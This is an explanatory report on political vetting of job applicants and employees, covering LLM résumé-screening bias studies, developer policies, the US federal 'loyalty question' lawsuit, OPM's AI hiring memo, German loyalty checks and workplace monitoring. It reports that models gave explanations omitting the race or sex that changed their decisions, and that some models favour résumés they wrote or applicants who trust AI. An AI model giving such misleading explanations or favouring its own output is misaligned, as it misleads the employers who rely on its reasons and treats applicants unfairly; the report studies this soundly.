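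People often write angrier things online than they put on a résumé. PsyPost's *Political doxing in the hiring process* covers experiments in which other people had exposed an applicant's politics without the applicant's consent. In the first, 392 full-time workers with hiring experience gave lower hiring ratings to applicants whose politics differed from theirs. The effect was larger when the exposed material was hostile, such as a meme about preferring to vote for a potato over a named politician, perhaps because it made the applicant seem unpleasant as well as partisan. Keeping politics off a résumé therefore doesn't remove the penalty if somebody else supplies the information.

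In Abel and colleagues' study, 52% of participants who had hired people were at least somewhat confident that they knew applicants' politics. Their guesses may often be wrong, but recruiters can still act on them.

### What a test of AI vetting would need

To test whether employers use AI to discover and act on applicants' politics, researchers would have to leave politics off the résumé and put it only where a search would find it. They would need convincing accounts with years of posts, and a control group of applicants who posted just as much about something else. Including applicants who were rude about a subject like football would help separate employers' dislike of politics from their dislike of rudeness.

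Fake accounts are hard to keep online, as Alizadeh and colleagues found when X suspended many of theirs. Commercial screening firms would be even harder to fool, because they check several identifiers and use paid data sources in which an invented person has no history. They also ask applicants to sign a consent form, and researchers who signed one for an invented person could get into legal trouble.

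An even bigger difficulty is that many employers won't look applicants up. Suppose one in ten searches for applicants before deciding whom to call back, and those employers penalize the wrong politics by five points. The average penalty across all employers is then only half a point. Researchers would need about 82,000 applications of each kind to detect it, by the rule of thumb given earlier. An audit with just two kinds of applicant would be nearly twice the size of the 84,000-application experiment on large companies. Recording which employers visited an applicant's own website would reveal some of the searches, but not those done through a chatbot or a data firm that never opened the site.

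A measurable penalty for applicants' politics wouldn't show that AI was involved, since a recruiter can find an obvious political post unaided. Researchers could test for AI's involvement by giving some applicants a party slogan at the top of their profile and others only small clues spread over hundreds of posts. Few recruiters would read enough to notice the small clues, so a penalty for those applicants would suggest that software had detected their politics. If a language model also ranked the applicants, researchers would have to separate its bias from the recruiter's.

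Researchers would also need to find out how recruiters use uncertain information. In the experiments so far, the political label was always correct. Suppose a model sorts applicants into two equally common parties and is right 80% of the time. Of the applicants it labels as supporters of the other party, 80% do support that party, as do 20% of those it labels as supporters of the recruiter's own party. A recruiter who understood this would apply only 60% of the usual penalty, while one who simply believed a fluent report would apply all of it, even to applicants the model had mislabeled. Researchers could test this without fake accounts by giving recruiters reports with different stated error rates.

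Callback audits would still miss checks that employers run between the interview and the offer, because fictitious applicants can't get that far. To study these checks, researchers would need the cooperation of a screening firm or large employer and the informed consent of real applicants. The firm could remove political material from a random half of its reports, and the researchers could compare hiring rates between the two halves. Firms that say their reports already exclude politics could use the same kind of experiment to check whether political information still gets through and affects who is hired.

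## How language models judge applicants' politics and what their makers forbid

An employer could tell a language model to rank one party's supporters below all other applicants. A model could also mark those supporters down when the employer had asked only for the best accountants, and the employer may never find out about the bias.

### The 2023 experiment

To test whether a model shows political bias without being asked to, researchers can give it the same résumé twice, changing only the applicant's party. This is much easier than auditing employers with fake applications, because the invented applicants don't need phone numbers or an online history.

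In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, Google's Bard and an early version of Claude on 334 anonymized résumés from people in IT, teaching and construction. They added names to the résumés and, in some versions, a sentence saying the applicant was proud to support the Democratic or the Republican Party through volunteer work. They then asked each model whether the résumé was appropriate for the job category, yes or no, and compared how many suitable Democrats and Republicans it accepted.

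Claude favoured Democrats, and its gaps by politics, pregnancy and parental leave mostly exceeded 15% and often exceeded 30%. GPT-3.5 favoured Democrats only for teaching jobs, where the gap was 30%, and Bard treated the parties about equally. None of the three models showed a detectable gap by race or gender, perhaps because their developers had focused on the most obvious kinds of discrimination.

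Claude was also much less accurate, answering correctly 68% of the time compared with about 94% for the other two models, so an irrelevant sentence may have changed its answer more easily. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5 was accurate overall and still had a large gap for teachers.

Veldanda and colleagues also had the models summarize the résumés. GPT-3.5 kept the applicant's party in 2% to 13% of its summaries, depending on the job and the applicant's race and sex, and Claude kept it in 18% to 38%. When the models judged the summaries instead of the full résumés, the political gaps were no longer significant. A summary can therefore remove political information, but it can also make a line from the bottom of a long résumé more noticeable to a recruiter who reads only the summary.

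With about 100 résumés per occupation, the experiment could detect only large gaps. Each résumé was also judged alone, whereas recruiters usually choose between applicants.

### What tests of newer models suggest

Developers have since replaced all three models several times. Newer tests that vary an applicant's party seem to be very rare, if any exist. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) cites only Veldanda and colleagues on political affiliation in its review of earlier research. The large hiring audits of 2026 vary race and gender.

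The results from 2023 are a poor guide to current models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on race, using more than 24,000 pairs of applications for each. It found that an earlier preference for White applicants had disappeared in models from 2024 onwards, which showed either no gap or a preference for Black applicants of up to three percentage points. GPT-3.5 favoured men by about two points, while the later models favoured women or neither sex. Political bias could have shrunk, grown or changed direction in the same period.

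Bias also depends on whether the decision helps or harms the person chosen. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman in many invented situations, swapping the sexes so that qualifications were equal. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the choice brought a benefit, such as a promotion or a loan, and 48.7% of the time when it brought a harm, such as a layoff.

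In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary, suggest jobs and write a recommendation for male and female versions of the same applicants. Every model's average salary estimate was 1% to 3% higher for the male versions, although part of the gap came from the adjectives the researchers had attached to each sex. GPT-4o-mini's top five jobs for the two versions overlapped only partly, but across the models the male versions' lists leaned only slightly more towards management. An employer who found no political bias in a model's shortlists would therefore still know little about the salaries it proposed.

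Simple tests can also miss bias that appears in realistic use. Karvonen and Marks told models not to discriminate and found gaps of less than 2% between Black and White applicants. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Gaps of up to 12% appeared, always in favour of Black applicants and women, even though the instruction not to discriminate remained.

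Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's race or sex was changed. None of the model's explanations mentioned either. If political bias works similarly, an employer can't rule it out by reading the reasons a model gives. The employer would have to change the party named on a résumé and see whether the decision changed.

An applicant doesn't have to state a trait for it to affect a model's judgment. In the same study, models favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college. Volunteer work that hints at an applicant's politics might have a similar effect, though Karvonen and Marks didn't test this.

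The closest recent test of how models judge an applicant's opinions concerns opinions about AI. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared résumés that expressed trust in AI with résumés that showed only familiarity with AI. Several models preferred the trusting applicant, while others had little preference or preferred the other applicant. Models can therefore respond to an applicant's attitudes as well as to demographic traits, but an attitude to AI is relevant to many jobs in a way that party affiliation is not.

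Some evidence also suggests how a political bias could arise inside a model. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress to look for signs of party in a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, a single measurement of this activity could be used to tell which was which about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the measured signal changed what the model wrote.

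Information about party is available to a model whenever it reads an applicant's posts, so unrequested bias is plausible. Karvonen and Marks neutralized models' internal signals for race and gender and reduced the gaps to below 2.5%, with little loss of general ability. The same might work for party, but it requires access to the model's internals, which employers who rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic don't have.

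### Opinions in conversation

Much more is known about the political positions that models express when asked. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called WorldPOLL from 4,600 controversial posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries. They asked nine models about each post in seven ways. Five were multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model agreed with the post, and the other two had the model write a reply or a comment. They counted a model as supporting or opposing a post only if its answers were reasonably consistent.

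On American posts, most models tended to support the Democrats and oppose the Republicans. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, supported affordable prescription drugs and opposed attacks on diversity programmes. It also opposed "partisan political accusations", an objection to tone as much as to policy. If one party's politicians post more insults, a model may oppose more of their posts regardless of how it would answer questions about their policies. Osman and colleagues warn that the results don't show that a model supports or opposes a whole political group.

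Many of the answers were also unstable. Gemma 3 12B, one of Google's smaller models, gave multiple-choice answers that were consistent enough to use for 1,460 of 2,000 posts. Its reply and comment took the same position as those answers for only 714 posts.

A lean of this kind does not necessarily affect how a model ranks applicants. A model comparing two accountants has pages of qualifications to consider and perhaps one line about a party, whereas a model asked about a politician's post has little except politics to respond to. Disagreeing with a party about immigration is also no reason to think its voters are worse accountants, and people separate the two judgments at least some of the time. Developers may also have trained a model not to discriminate in decisions without changing what it says about policy.

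A model that sounds neutral may still rank applicants unfairly. Osman and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions made neutral answers more common, from 3% to 22% in Gemma's case. Such training might change what a model says about politics without changing how it judges people. Only a test that varies the applicant's party can show whether a given model ranks applicants fairly.

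The recruiter's own politics could also influence the result, because many AI assistants now store facts about their users. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six models a stored note that the user was a Republican. The sources they cited shifted to the right, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The shift was statistically significant for only two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A note that the user was a Democrat had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant compared with no note. None of the questions was about job applicants, but two recruiters with different politics who asked the same assistant about the same controversial applicant might read different accounts.

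### Scores that change from one attempt to the next

Models can also treat applicants unequally at random. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, reports tests of two commercial recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The campaign group created ten identical job listings and ten identical candidates, and had each candidate apply for one listing. Each platform gave the identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected.

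Both platforms also gave higher scores to generic CVs written by ChatGPT than to human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities. TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* describes a similar result from the University of Maryland, in which models chose résumés they had written over human-written ones 67% to 82% of the time. The order of applicants matters too, as most of Rozado's 20 models tended to pick whichever person came first when the choice brought a benefit.

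Manatal is particularly relevant to political vetting because it also builds profiles of applicants from their public social media data. Privacy International tested the scores but did not test whether an applicant's posts affected the scores.

Judgments can vary even more between models than within a single model. Koizumi, Dhingra and Hasan (2026), in *The Unbearable Darkness Of Being (In The Job Market)*, collected résumés from 72 students at a large US university, who also completed a standard personality questionnaire. Three models then guessed each student's personality from the résumé. Their guesses were poor and agreed with one another less than chance would predict, partly because models consistently guessed too high or too low on particular traits. A résumé contains little evidence of personality, and for most people even less of politics, so an employer that switched models could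 get a different political profile of the same applicant.

Random variation also makes a real political bias harder to find. Suppose a model's scores for the same résumé typically vary by about eight points (one standard deviation), and supporting the wrong party costs an applicant two points. If an employer scored one Democratic and one Republican version of a résumé, the favoured version would come out ahead only about 57% of the time, against 50% with no bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting the penalty, the employer would need to score each version about

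16 × 8² / 2² = 256

times. An applicant, who gets one score and never sees it, has no chance of noticing. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) allowed for such variation by having each of four models score every résumé 20 times, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero.

Random variation in scores helps and harms both parties' supporters equally, so unlike a bias, it doesn't push one side out of a workplace. But if a rejected applicant complained that the software had penalized their politics, the employer could easily use this variation as an excuse, because the same CV might have scored ten points higher on another day.

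### What the developers forbid

An employer who wants a politically one-sided shortlist can get one from any model that follows instructions, even an unbiased one. The companies that run the main models restrict such uses in their terms. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 barred customers from classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, including by inferring sensitive attributes. They also barred customers from automating high-stakes employment decisions without human review.

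Anthropic's policy of September 2025 treated hiring as a high-risk use. For consumer-facing products, it required a qualified person to review the output and the business to disclose its use of AI. It also prohibited rating people on their trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibited automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in areas such as employment, unless a human supervised them. Meta prohibited the use of its downloadable Llama models for unlawful discrimination in employment and for inferring sensitive information about people without the right to do so. Companies revise these policies often, and employers must follow the current version.

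Rules about human review would do little to stop deliberate political vetting, because a recruiter who has asked for a list without Republicans can review it and approve it. Rules against inferring sensitive attributes are more useful, but it is unclear whether they apply when an applicant has openly stated a party and the model only has to report it.

A developer will rarely see why a customer is asking, so much depends on whether the model itself refuses. The evidence on this is indirect. When Veldanda and colleagues asked for summaries of résumés that mentioned a political party, Bard blocked 10% to 30% of them, while GPT-3.5 and Claude summarized them all. Bard blocked even more of the résumés that mentioned a pregnancy and gave only an error message, so the blocking may have had nothing to do with politics. In Ko and colleagues' tests, a privacy instruction stopped most attempts to identify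 people but somewhat hindered ordinary work.

A proper test would ask current models to rank applicants by party, both explicitly and in disguised terms. Models would probably refuse "reject the Democrats" more often than a request for people who fit the company's culture, with that culture described in terms only one side would recognize as its own. The disguised request closely resembles the careers-page text in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, which many honest employers would include.

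The rules of a hosted service don't bind someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because that person isn't using the service. The company also never sees their requests. Meta's conditions come with the model as part of its licence, but Meta would have to learn of a breach before it could act.

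## Political tests in government hiring

A government needs some staff who share its aims, whereas a private employer has little reason to ask an accountant about politics. A US president fills roughly 4,000 posts with political appointees, such as cabinet secretaries and their advisers, and can reasonably choose people who want the president's programme to succeed. The other two million or so civilian employees, including space researchers and nurses in veterans' hospitals, are supposed to get their jobs on merit. The next president, perhaps from the other party, will depend on them too.

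The United States once filled ordinary government jobs on political grounds as well. In 1881 Charles Guiteau, who thought his campaigning had earned him a federal job, shot President James Garfield. Congress responded with the Pendleton Act of 1883, the basis of today's merit system. This history appears in a brief from a recent lawsuit over whether the government has started testing applicants' politics again (posted by Protect Democracy, 2026).

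### The loyalty question

On 29 May 2025 the White House and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, issued the Merit Hiring Plan. It directed agencies to add four short essay questions to job announcements at grade GS-05 or above, roughly the starting level for new graduates. The third question, which critics call the loyalty question, asked applicants how they would help "advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities". It also asked them to name one or two that were "significant to you" and explain how they would help implement them.

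On 11 June Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, complained to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal watchdog, that the essays were an illegal political test. Twelve days later OPM told agencies to treat the answers like a cover letter. Agencies could not score them, use them to decide whether someone was qualified, or impose an "ideological litmus test". Applicants could leave the essays blank. An OPM spokeswoman said the questions "were never meant to serve as any sort of litmus test", according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires*.

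The same guidance said the hiring manager would read the answers, and agency leaders or their designees would read those of anyone recommended for the job. Agency leaders are mostly political appointees. In October 2025 President Donald Trump also ordered each agency to set up a committee, including senior appointees, to approve filling vacancies. OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026) says these committees must follow merit principles when approving selections.

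The essays spread slowly at first. In 2025, while most agencies were under a hiring freeze, News From The States cited an analysis that found them on 849 postings, just over 4% of the questionnaires on the government's jobs site. That September, OPM told agencies to start using them immediately.

### AFGE v. Kupor

Three unions, led by the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), sued OPM and its director, Scott Kupor, in a Massachusetts federal court on 6 November 2025. They argued that the question tied jobs to political beliefs, which Supreme Court rulings on patronage forbid for most government posts. They also said it pushed applicants to express support they might not feel and discouraged others from applying.

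Their other main argument was that OPM had never explained what the question was for. If nobody may score the answers or use them to screen people out, it is unclear what an agency's political leaders are supposed to do with them. The unions argued that a rule with no stated purpose is "arbitrary and capricious" and so violates the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how agencies make rules.

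Kupor replied that the essays were strictly optional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring* (2025). In December the government told the court there was no evidence that the question hurt anyone's chances of being hired, according to Law360's summary of *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Kupor et al*.

A supporter of the question could add that civil servants must carry out an elected president's lawful policies even if they dislike them, so it is fair to ask how they would do it. An applicant for a purchasing job could answer by describing how to apply a new procurement order, without praising anyone. The request for policies "significant to you" is harder to defend on these grounds, because an employee can implement an order competently without caring about it.

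In April 2026, the unions disputed the claim that the essays were optional, telling the court they had learned that applicants could not skip the question, according to FedManager's *Federal Unions Escalate Challenge Over OPM Hiring Essays*. Judge George O'Toole had held a hearing in March but hadn't ruled by June, so the unions asked an appeals court to make him decide, according to *Unions urge court to force ruling in ‘loyalty question’ lawsuit* (Wagner, 2026).

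O'Toole suspended the question on 11 September 2026. *Court blocks OPM 'loyalty question' from use in agency job applications* (Bracken, 2026) reports that he thought the unions were likely to show that the government had "no legitimate governmental interest" in asking applicants for civil service jobs about their political beliefs, and that the question was not narrowly tailored. He also accepted that one of the federal workers who gave evidence under pseudonyms had reasonably read the question as asking for her personal political views, and he counted this as an injury.

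This reasoning mostly avoids the government's point about evidence. If being made to answer is itself the harm, the unions don't have to find someone who lost a job over an answer. Finding one would have been very difficult, since agencies kept no scores and rejected applicants rarely learn why. Some of the harm also falls on people who never apply. FedScoop describes a Department of Veterans Affairs employee who decided not to apply for several federal jobs because of the question. The employee later applied for another post, wrote that the question was optional and declined to answer it, and still felt uneasy.

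The order is a stay, which blocks the question until the court says otherwise but doesn't settle the case. O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers applicants had already given, according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications*. Agencies may therefore still hold and use many people's written statements about the president's policies.

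Two weeks later, OPM replaced the question with one that is less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions (Wagner, 2026, *Following court order, OPM replaces “favorite EO” question for jobseekers*). The new question is easier to defend. But Ruch (2026), in *New Federal Hires*, a commentary for PEER, argues that the administration still cares more about whether recruits fit its priorities than about merit.

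### The August 2026 memo on AI

On 27 August 2026, two weeks before the stay, OPM urged agencies to use AI throughout hiring. OPM wrote in *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* that filling a federal job took 87 days on average and that agencies were being too cautious about AI.

The caution came from a policy that the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. The policy requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect people. The safeguards include testing a system before use, assessing its likely impact and monitoring it for harm. The policy presumes that AI used to screen applicants or decide whom to hire is high-impact.

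An agency can overcome that presumption by documenting that the AI's output isn't a "principal basis" for the decision. Kupor (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, explains how OPM would apply this test. Agencies should ask what justified the decision. If software summarizes an application, and an official then reads the application and reaches an independent conclusion, the official's judgment is the justification and the AI generally isn't high-impact. If the official just repeats the software's reasons, the AI is high-impact, even though a person approved the decision.

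Even using software to score and rank applicants can fall outside the extra safeguards if each score can be traced to the agency's adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own responses, and an official can check how the software arrived at it. In either case, agencies must protect applicants' data and keep records that auditors can examine.

In *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, welcomes the clearer instructions but objects that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without counting as high-impact. Anex-Ries calls the treatment of applicant evaluation the "most striking example". An AI summary or recommendation will probably influence whoever reads it. Anex-Ries also points out, as Kupor's memo does, that the high-impact label doesn't ban a tool. The label only requires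 safeguards.

The memo's test is sensible in principle, but it relies on officials doing the reading that the AI is meant to save them. If 500 people apply for a post, each with a two-page résumé of 900 words and four essays of 200 words, officials have 850,000 words to read, which takes about 57 hours. An official under pressure to hire faster will be tempted to read the summaries and only glance at the rest, and the agency's paperwork might not show the difference.

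Even when a decision can be traced to a stated reason, that reason may not be the real one. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, a model's explanations never mentioned race or sex, though these had changed its decisions. A model that marked someone down for their politics might likewise cite a real gap in their experience instead.

### Whether AI has scored the answers

No public evidence shows that any agency has used AI to score or sort answers to the loyalty question. Kupor's memo doesn't mention the essays, and scoring them would break OPM's June 2025 guidance. The plaintiffs mainly objected to political appointees reading the answers, which requires no software.

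But someone could easily give a language model each answer, ask it to rate the writer's support for the president's agenda, and then sort the applicants by rating. At the prices in Hilbig's tests, rating 10,000 short texts would cost about $2 to $43, and essays of up to 200 words might cost somewhat more.

Essays also remove most of the difficulties that a private employer faces. Nobody has to find the applicant's online accounts, because the answer is submitted under the applicant's name. The model doesn't have to infer politics from remarks about religion or football, because the question is directly about policy. Everyone answers the same question at about the same length, so the answers are easy to compare.

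But a score would measure how much support an applicant was willing to express, which may differ from how much they felt. A cynic who wants the job can write 200 enthusiastic words, while a sincere supporter who writes dryly might get a middling score. Applicants had to certify that they had not used AI to write their answers, but that is hard to enforce. The June guidance contains no rule on whether agencies could use AI to read those answers.

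Leaving an answer blank can also hint at an applicant's politics. Suppose half of 1,000 applicants support the president, and 80% of the supporters answer the question but only 40% of the others do. Then 100 supporters and 300 others would leave it blank, so someone who passed over every applicant without an answer would remove three non-supporters for every supporter. Telling applicants that the question is optional doesn't prevent this.

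A summary could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. The essays were part of the application packet that went to the hiring manager, and OPM now encourages agencies to have AI summarize applicants' documents. If the essays were included, the manager might read in the summary that an applicant "strongly supports the administration's energy agenda" before reading about the applicant's experience. Agencies could avoid this by not giving the essays to a model.

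### Loyalty checks in Germany

Germany openly tests applicants for one kind of political loyalty. By law, only people who can be relied on to defend the "free democratic basic order" at all times may become career civil servants, a group that includes police officers and many teachers. Judges have a separate legal status but must meet the same requirement. The Federal Constitutional Court defines this order by the core principles of human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Applicants can pass even if they want to abolish the government's whole programme or campaign against it.

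The hiring authority makes the decision, and procedures differ between the 16 states. Bavaria has applicants complete a questionnaire about membership of extremist organizations. Authorities can also request information about an applicant from the domestic intelligence service, which monitors groups it considers hostile to the constitution. The authority must base any doubts on facts about the individual and let the applicant respond. A rejected applicant can challenge the decision in an administrative court, but the authority only has to show reasonable doubt about the applicant's loyalty.

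Under the Radicals Decree of 1972, West German authorities routinely asked the intelligence service about nearly all applicants for government jobs. Common estimates are about 3.5 million checks and 1,250 rejections, or one rejection for every 2,800 checks. Most of those affected were on the left, and many were teachers. The federal government gave up routine checks in 1979, and Bavaria was the last state to do so, in 1991. In 2023 Winfried Kretschmann, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, expressed regret to people the decree had wronged. He had nearly been kept out of teaching himself.

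Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1975 that a public authority could consider membership of a legal party as one factor among others in hiring. In 1995 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, by ten votes to nine, that Germany had violated the rights of Dorothea Vogt, a teacher who was dismissed for her activities in the German Communist Party although nobody had criticized her teaching.

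The current dispute is about the far-right AfD, which won 20.8% of the vote in the February 2025 federal election. That May the federal intelligence service classified the whole party as confirmed right-wing extremist, but suspended the label within a week, after the AfD sued. In July Rhineland-Palatinate announced that applicants would have to declare whether they had belonged to a listed extremist organization in the past five years, and that the list would include the AfD. This sounded like a ban on AfD members, and after an outcry the state stressed that it would judge each case individually. Other states took different approaches, so an AfD member's prospects depended partly on where they applied.

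Supporters of the checks point out that many officials in the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy before Hitler, had little loyalty to it. They argue that the state shouldn't give weapons and powers of arrest to people who reject equal rights for some of the citizens they police. This argument is stronger than any for testing support for a president's executive orders, because it concerns how officials would treat the public.

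Critics reply that the AfD is legal and that many of its members have done nothing against the constitution. They also worry that the intelligence services that do the classifying answer to interior ministers from rival parties. If the AfD gained control of a state interior ministry, it could use the same questionnaires and lists against its own opponents.

Under the Radicals Decree, authorities relied on what the intelligence service already had in its files. Language models would let an authority also read every applicant's public posts at little cost. Few applicants are likely to be hostile to the constitution, so even with a fairly accurate tool, most of the people flagged would be loyal, as in the earlier example about Communists in the US government. In Germany, those loyal applicants would then have to dispel the doubt the software had raised.

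## Monitoring and dismissal of current employees

Employers can find out more about their staff than about applicants because they know exactly who an employee is, hold years of that person's messages, and can repeat a check as often as they like.

Administrators of Slack, Zoom, Google Workspace and Microsoft Teams may be able to read direct messages, emails and meeting notes, according to Just Security, a law and policy site. AI assistants in meeting software also keep taking notes while colleagues chat "off the record". An employer that reads these messages doesn't have to match accounts to names, a step that causes many mistakes about applicants. It would have to do so if it also wanted to read employees' personal accounts.

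Employers have less excuse for judging current employees by their politics than for judging applicants that way. In Abel and colleagues' experiment, participants made lower offers to the other party's supporters, largely because they expected worse work from them. A manager who has watched an accountant do the job for six years doesn't need to guess how well the accountant works. Firing a good employee also costs the employer more than rejecting a good applicant, because the employer has to train a replacement and may face a lawsuit.

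### Scheduled rescreening

In August 2025 the screening firm Fama launched Pulse, which repeats its check of a person's public posts after they have started the job. The employer sets the interval between checks in whole months. Each time, Fama checks the accounts it already knows about, looks for new ones, and flags only material that has appeared since the last report, according to its *Product Release Notes*.

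Fama's launch announcement (2025) describes Pulse as "Ongoing Insight, No Monitoring". Pulse doesn't watch employees continuously or read their private messages, as some software does. But each check starts where the last one ended, so a monthly subscription covers every public post that stays online until the next check. Most employees would probably call that monitoring, even with a delay of up to a month.

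Fama sells Pulse as a way to find threats, harassment and violence early, and notes that nearly one in four incidents of workplace violence involves a current employee. Rescreening staff would do nothing about the other incidents, which are the majority. Fama's standard categories leave out politics, but an employer that had added political keywords to the first check could presumably keep them in later ones, since a Pulse subscription can start from any completed misconduct report.

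Repeating a check also repeats its mistakes. Suppose a company rescreens 2,000 employees every month, and each check wrongly flags 0.5% of them, or ten people. If the mistakes are unrelated from month to month, the share of employees wrongly flagged at least once in five years is

1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26

or about 520 people. In practice the mistakes would tend to fall on the same people, such as the habitually sarcastic. Fewer employees would then get a wrong flag, but some of them would get one again and again, and a manager might take the repetition as confirmation.

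### The Environmental Protection Agency

In April 2025 Reuters reported that appointees of Donald Trump had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), was using AI to search staff communications for hostility to Trump or Musk.

*Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, draws on interviews with nearly 20 people who knew about DOGE's operations, but its claim about AI monitoring comes from three anonymous sources. Two described what appointees had told managers, including that the monitoring covered Microsoft Teams. The third said that staff "have been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language". All three were passing on what other people had said, and Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using the software.

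The EPA replied that it was looking at AI to improve efficiency but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE". This didn't address whether AI was reading messages. In *Federal Workers Fear Musk's ‘Efficiency’ Agency Is Using AI to Spy*, Berg and Gedeon quote the EPA as also denying that it was monitoring or transcribing "phone calls, meetings, or calendar entries", a list that leaves out email and chat. The White House said that nothing in their article was true.

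Berg and Gedeon also spoke to an EPA employee whose managers had given staff the same warning at a meeting. This adds less support than it seems to, because the managers may have been repeating what the same few appointees told them, and the appointees could have exaggerated to frighten people. But cost is no reason to doubt the story, since classifying a million short messages would cost between about $240 and $4,300 at the prices in Hilbig's tests.

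Several groups have requested records that could show whether the scanning took place. EPIC (2025), a privacy organization, filed requests with the EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and DOGE within a month of the report, and the watchdog American Oversight also requested records on AI use. In March 2026, PEER (2026) asked the EPA for any keyword lists and any reports scoring employees on "agency alignment", and complained that the agency had still not explained in detail how it used AI. No records made public so far confirm or rule out the scanning.

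In October 2026 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the Office of Personnel Management had illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, according to FedScoop's *OPM illegally shared millions of employee records with DOGE, federal judge rules* (2026). The ruling concerned personnel records and does not show that anyone searched messages for disloyalty.

There is much better evidence that the EPA punished staff who criticized it openly, and officials identified those people by hand. The Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026) counts about 270 current and former employees who signed a public "Declaration of Dissent" on 30 June 2025. *Inside EPA’s hunt for employees who signed the dissent letter* (Bogardus, 2025) uses internal emails to describe what followed. One official colour-coded 215 names and found that 160 belonged to current employees. When the organizers took the names offline, another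 official recovered them from an internet archive. By 3 July the EPA had put 145 people on leave, and it searched their work computers and email accounts.

Most of them eventually served two-week suspensions without pay. The main union counted ten employees who received notices of proposed removal and six probationary employees whom the EPA dismissed. The agency said it had no tolerance for officials "unlawfully undermining" the administration's agenda, but a career lawyer had warned its leaders of legal risk, according to E&E News' *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite ‘legal risk’ warning*. Seven of the fired signers have sued. They say the EPA picked them because they had fewer job protections, according to *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (Wagner, 2026).

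In 2025 an analyst at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, offered to tell the EPA's head which employees were critical of the president, according to *Trump ally offered Zeldin dirt on EPA staff* (Bogardus, 2026).

### The dismissals after Charlie Kirk's death

On 10 September 2025 a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, at a university event in Utah. Within two months, employers had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined more than 600 people over what they said about the killing. That count comes from a Reuters review, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The Charlie Kirk purge* (2025), and is probably too low because many employers don't disclose dismissals.

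Some of the posts, such as "One down, plenty to go", welcomed the killing. Others only criticized Kirk's politics, and at least a dozen of the people who lost their jobs or were suspended had condemned the shooting. Lauren Vaughn, a kindergarten assistant in South Carolina, quoted Kirk's remark that some gun deaths were "worth it" to preserve the right to bear arms, and added "Thoughts and prayers".

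Most of the posts reached employers through other social media users. People took screenshots and sent them to influencers, who published them with the writer's name and workplace. Libs of TikTok, a widely followed account run by Chaya Raichik, had named 37 people by the end of the first night and at least 134 within a week. Followers then phoned and emailed the employers, often hundreds of times. Vice President JD Vance encouraged them to "call their employer".

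Anonymous organizers also tried to build a database, claiming to have identified more than 60,000 people and saying they wanted to "clear out Leftwing Radicals" from American institutions, according to Axios' *Thousands flagged online for cheering Charlie Kirk's death* (2025). RNZ (2025) reported that an earlier version of the site had published only a few dozen of the 30,000 submissions it claimed, that few of those published seemed to call for violence, and that it went offline within days. Salon's *Efforts to avenge Charlie Kirk’s death have fallen apart everywhere* (2025) reported that these organized efforts had mostly vanished by late October.

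### Employers' reasons

Schools mostly said that the posts had disrupted teaching. Delta Air Lines cited its values and social media policy, and United Airlines cited "zero tolerance" for attempts to justify political violence. Many employers had tightened their policies after the Hamas attack of October 2023, according to Axios' *What's different about the Charlie Kirk firings* (2025). Supporters of the dismissals argued that people in positions of trust, such as doctors and teachers, should meet a higher standard.

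These reasons are strongest for posts that wished for more killings. A patient could reasonably worry about a nurse who wrote such a post. The reasons are much weaker for someone like Vaughn, whose school district said her post "appeared to endorse" the murder.

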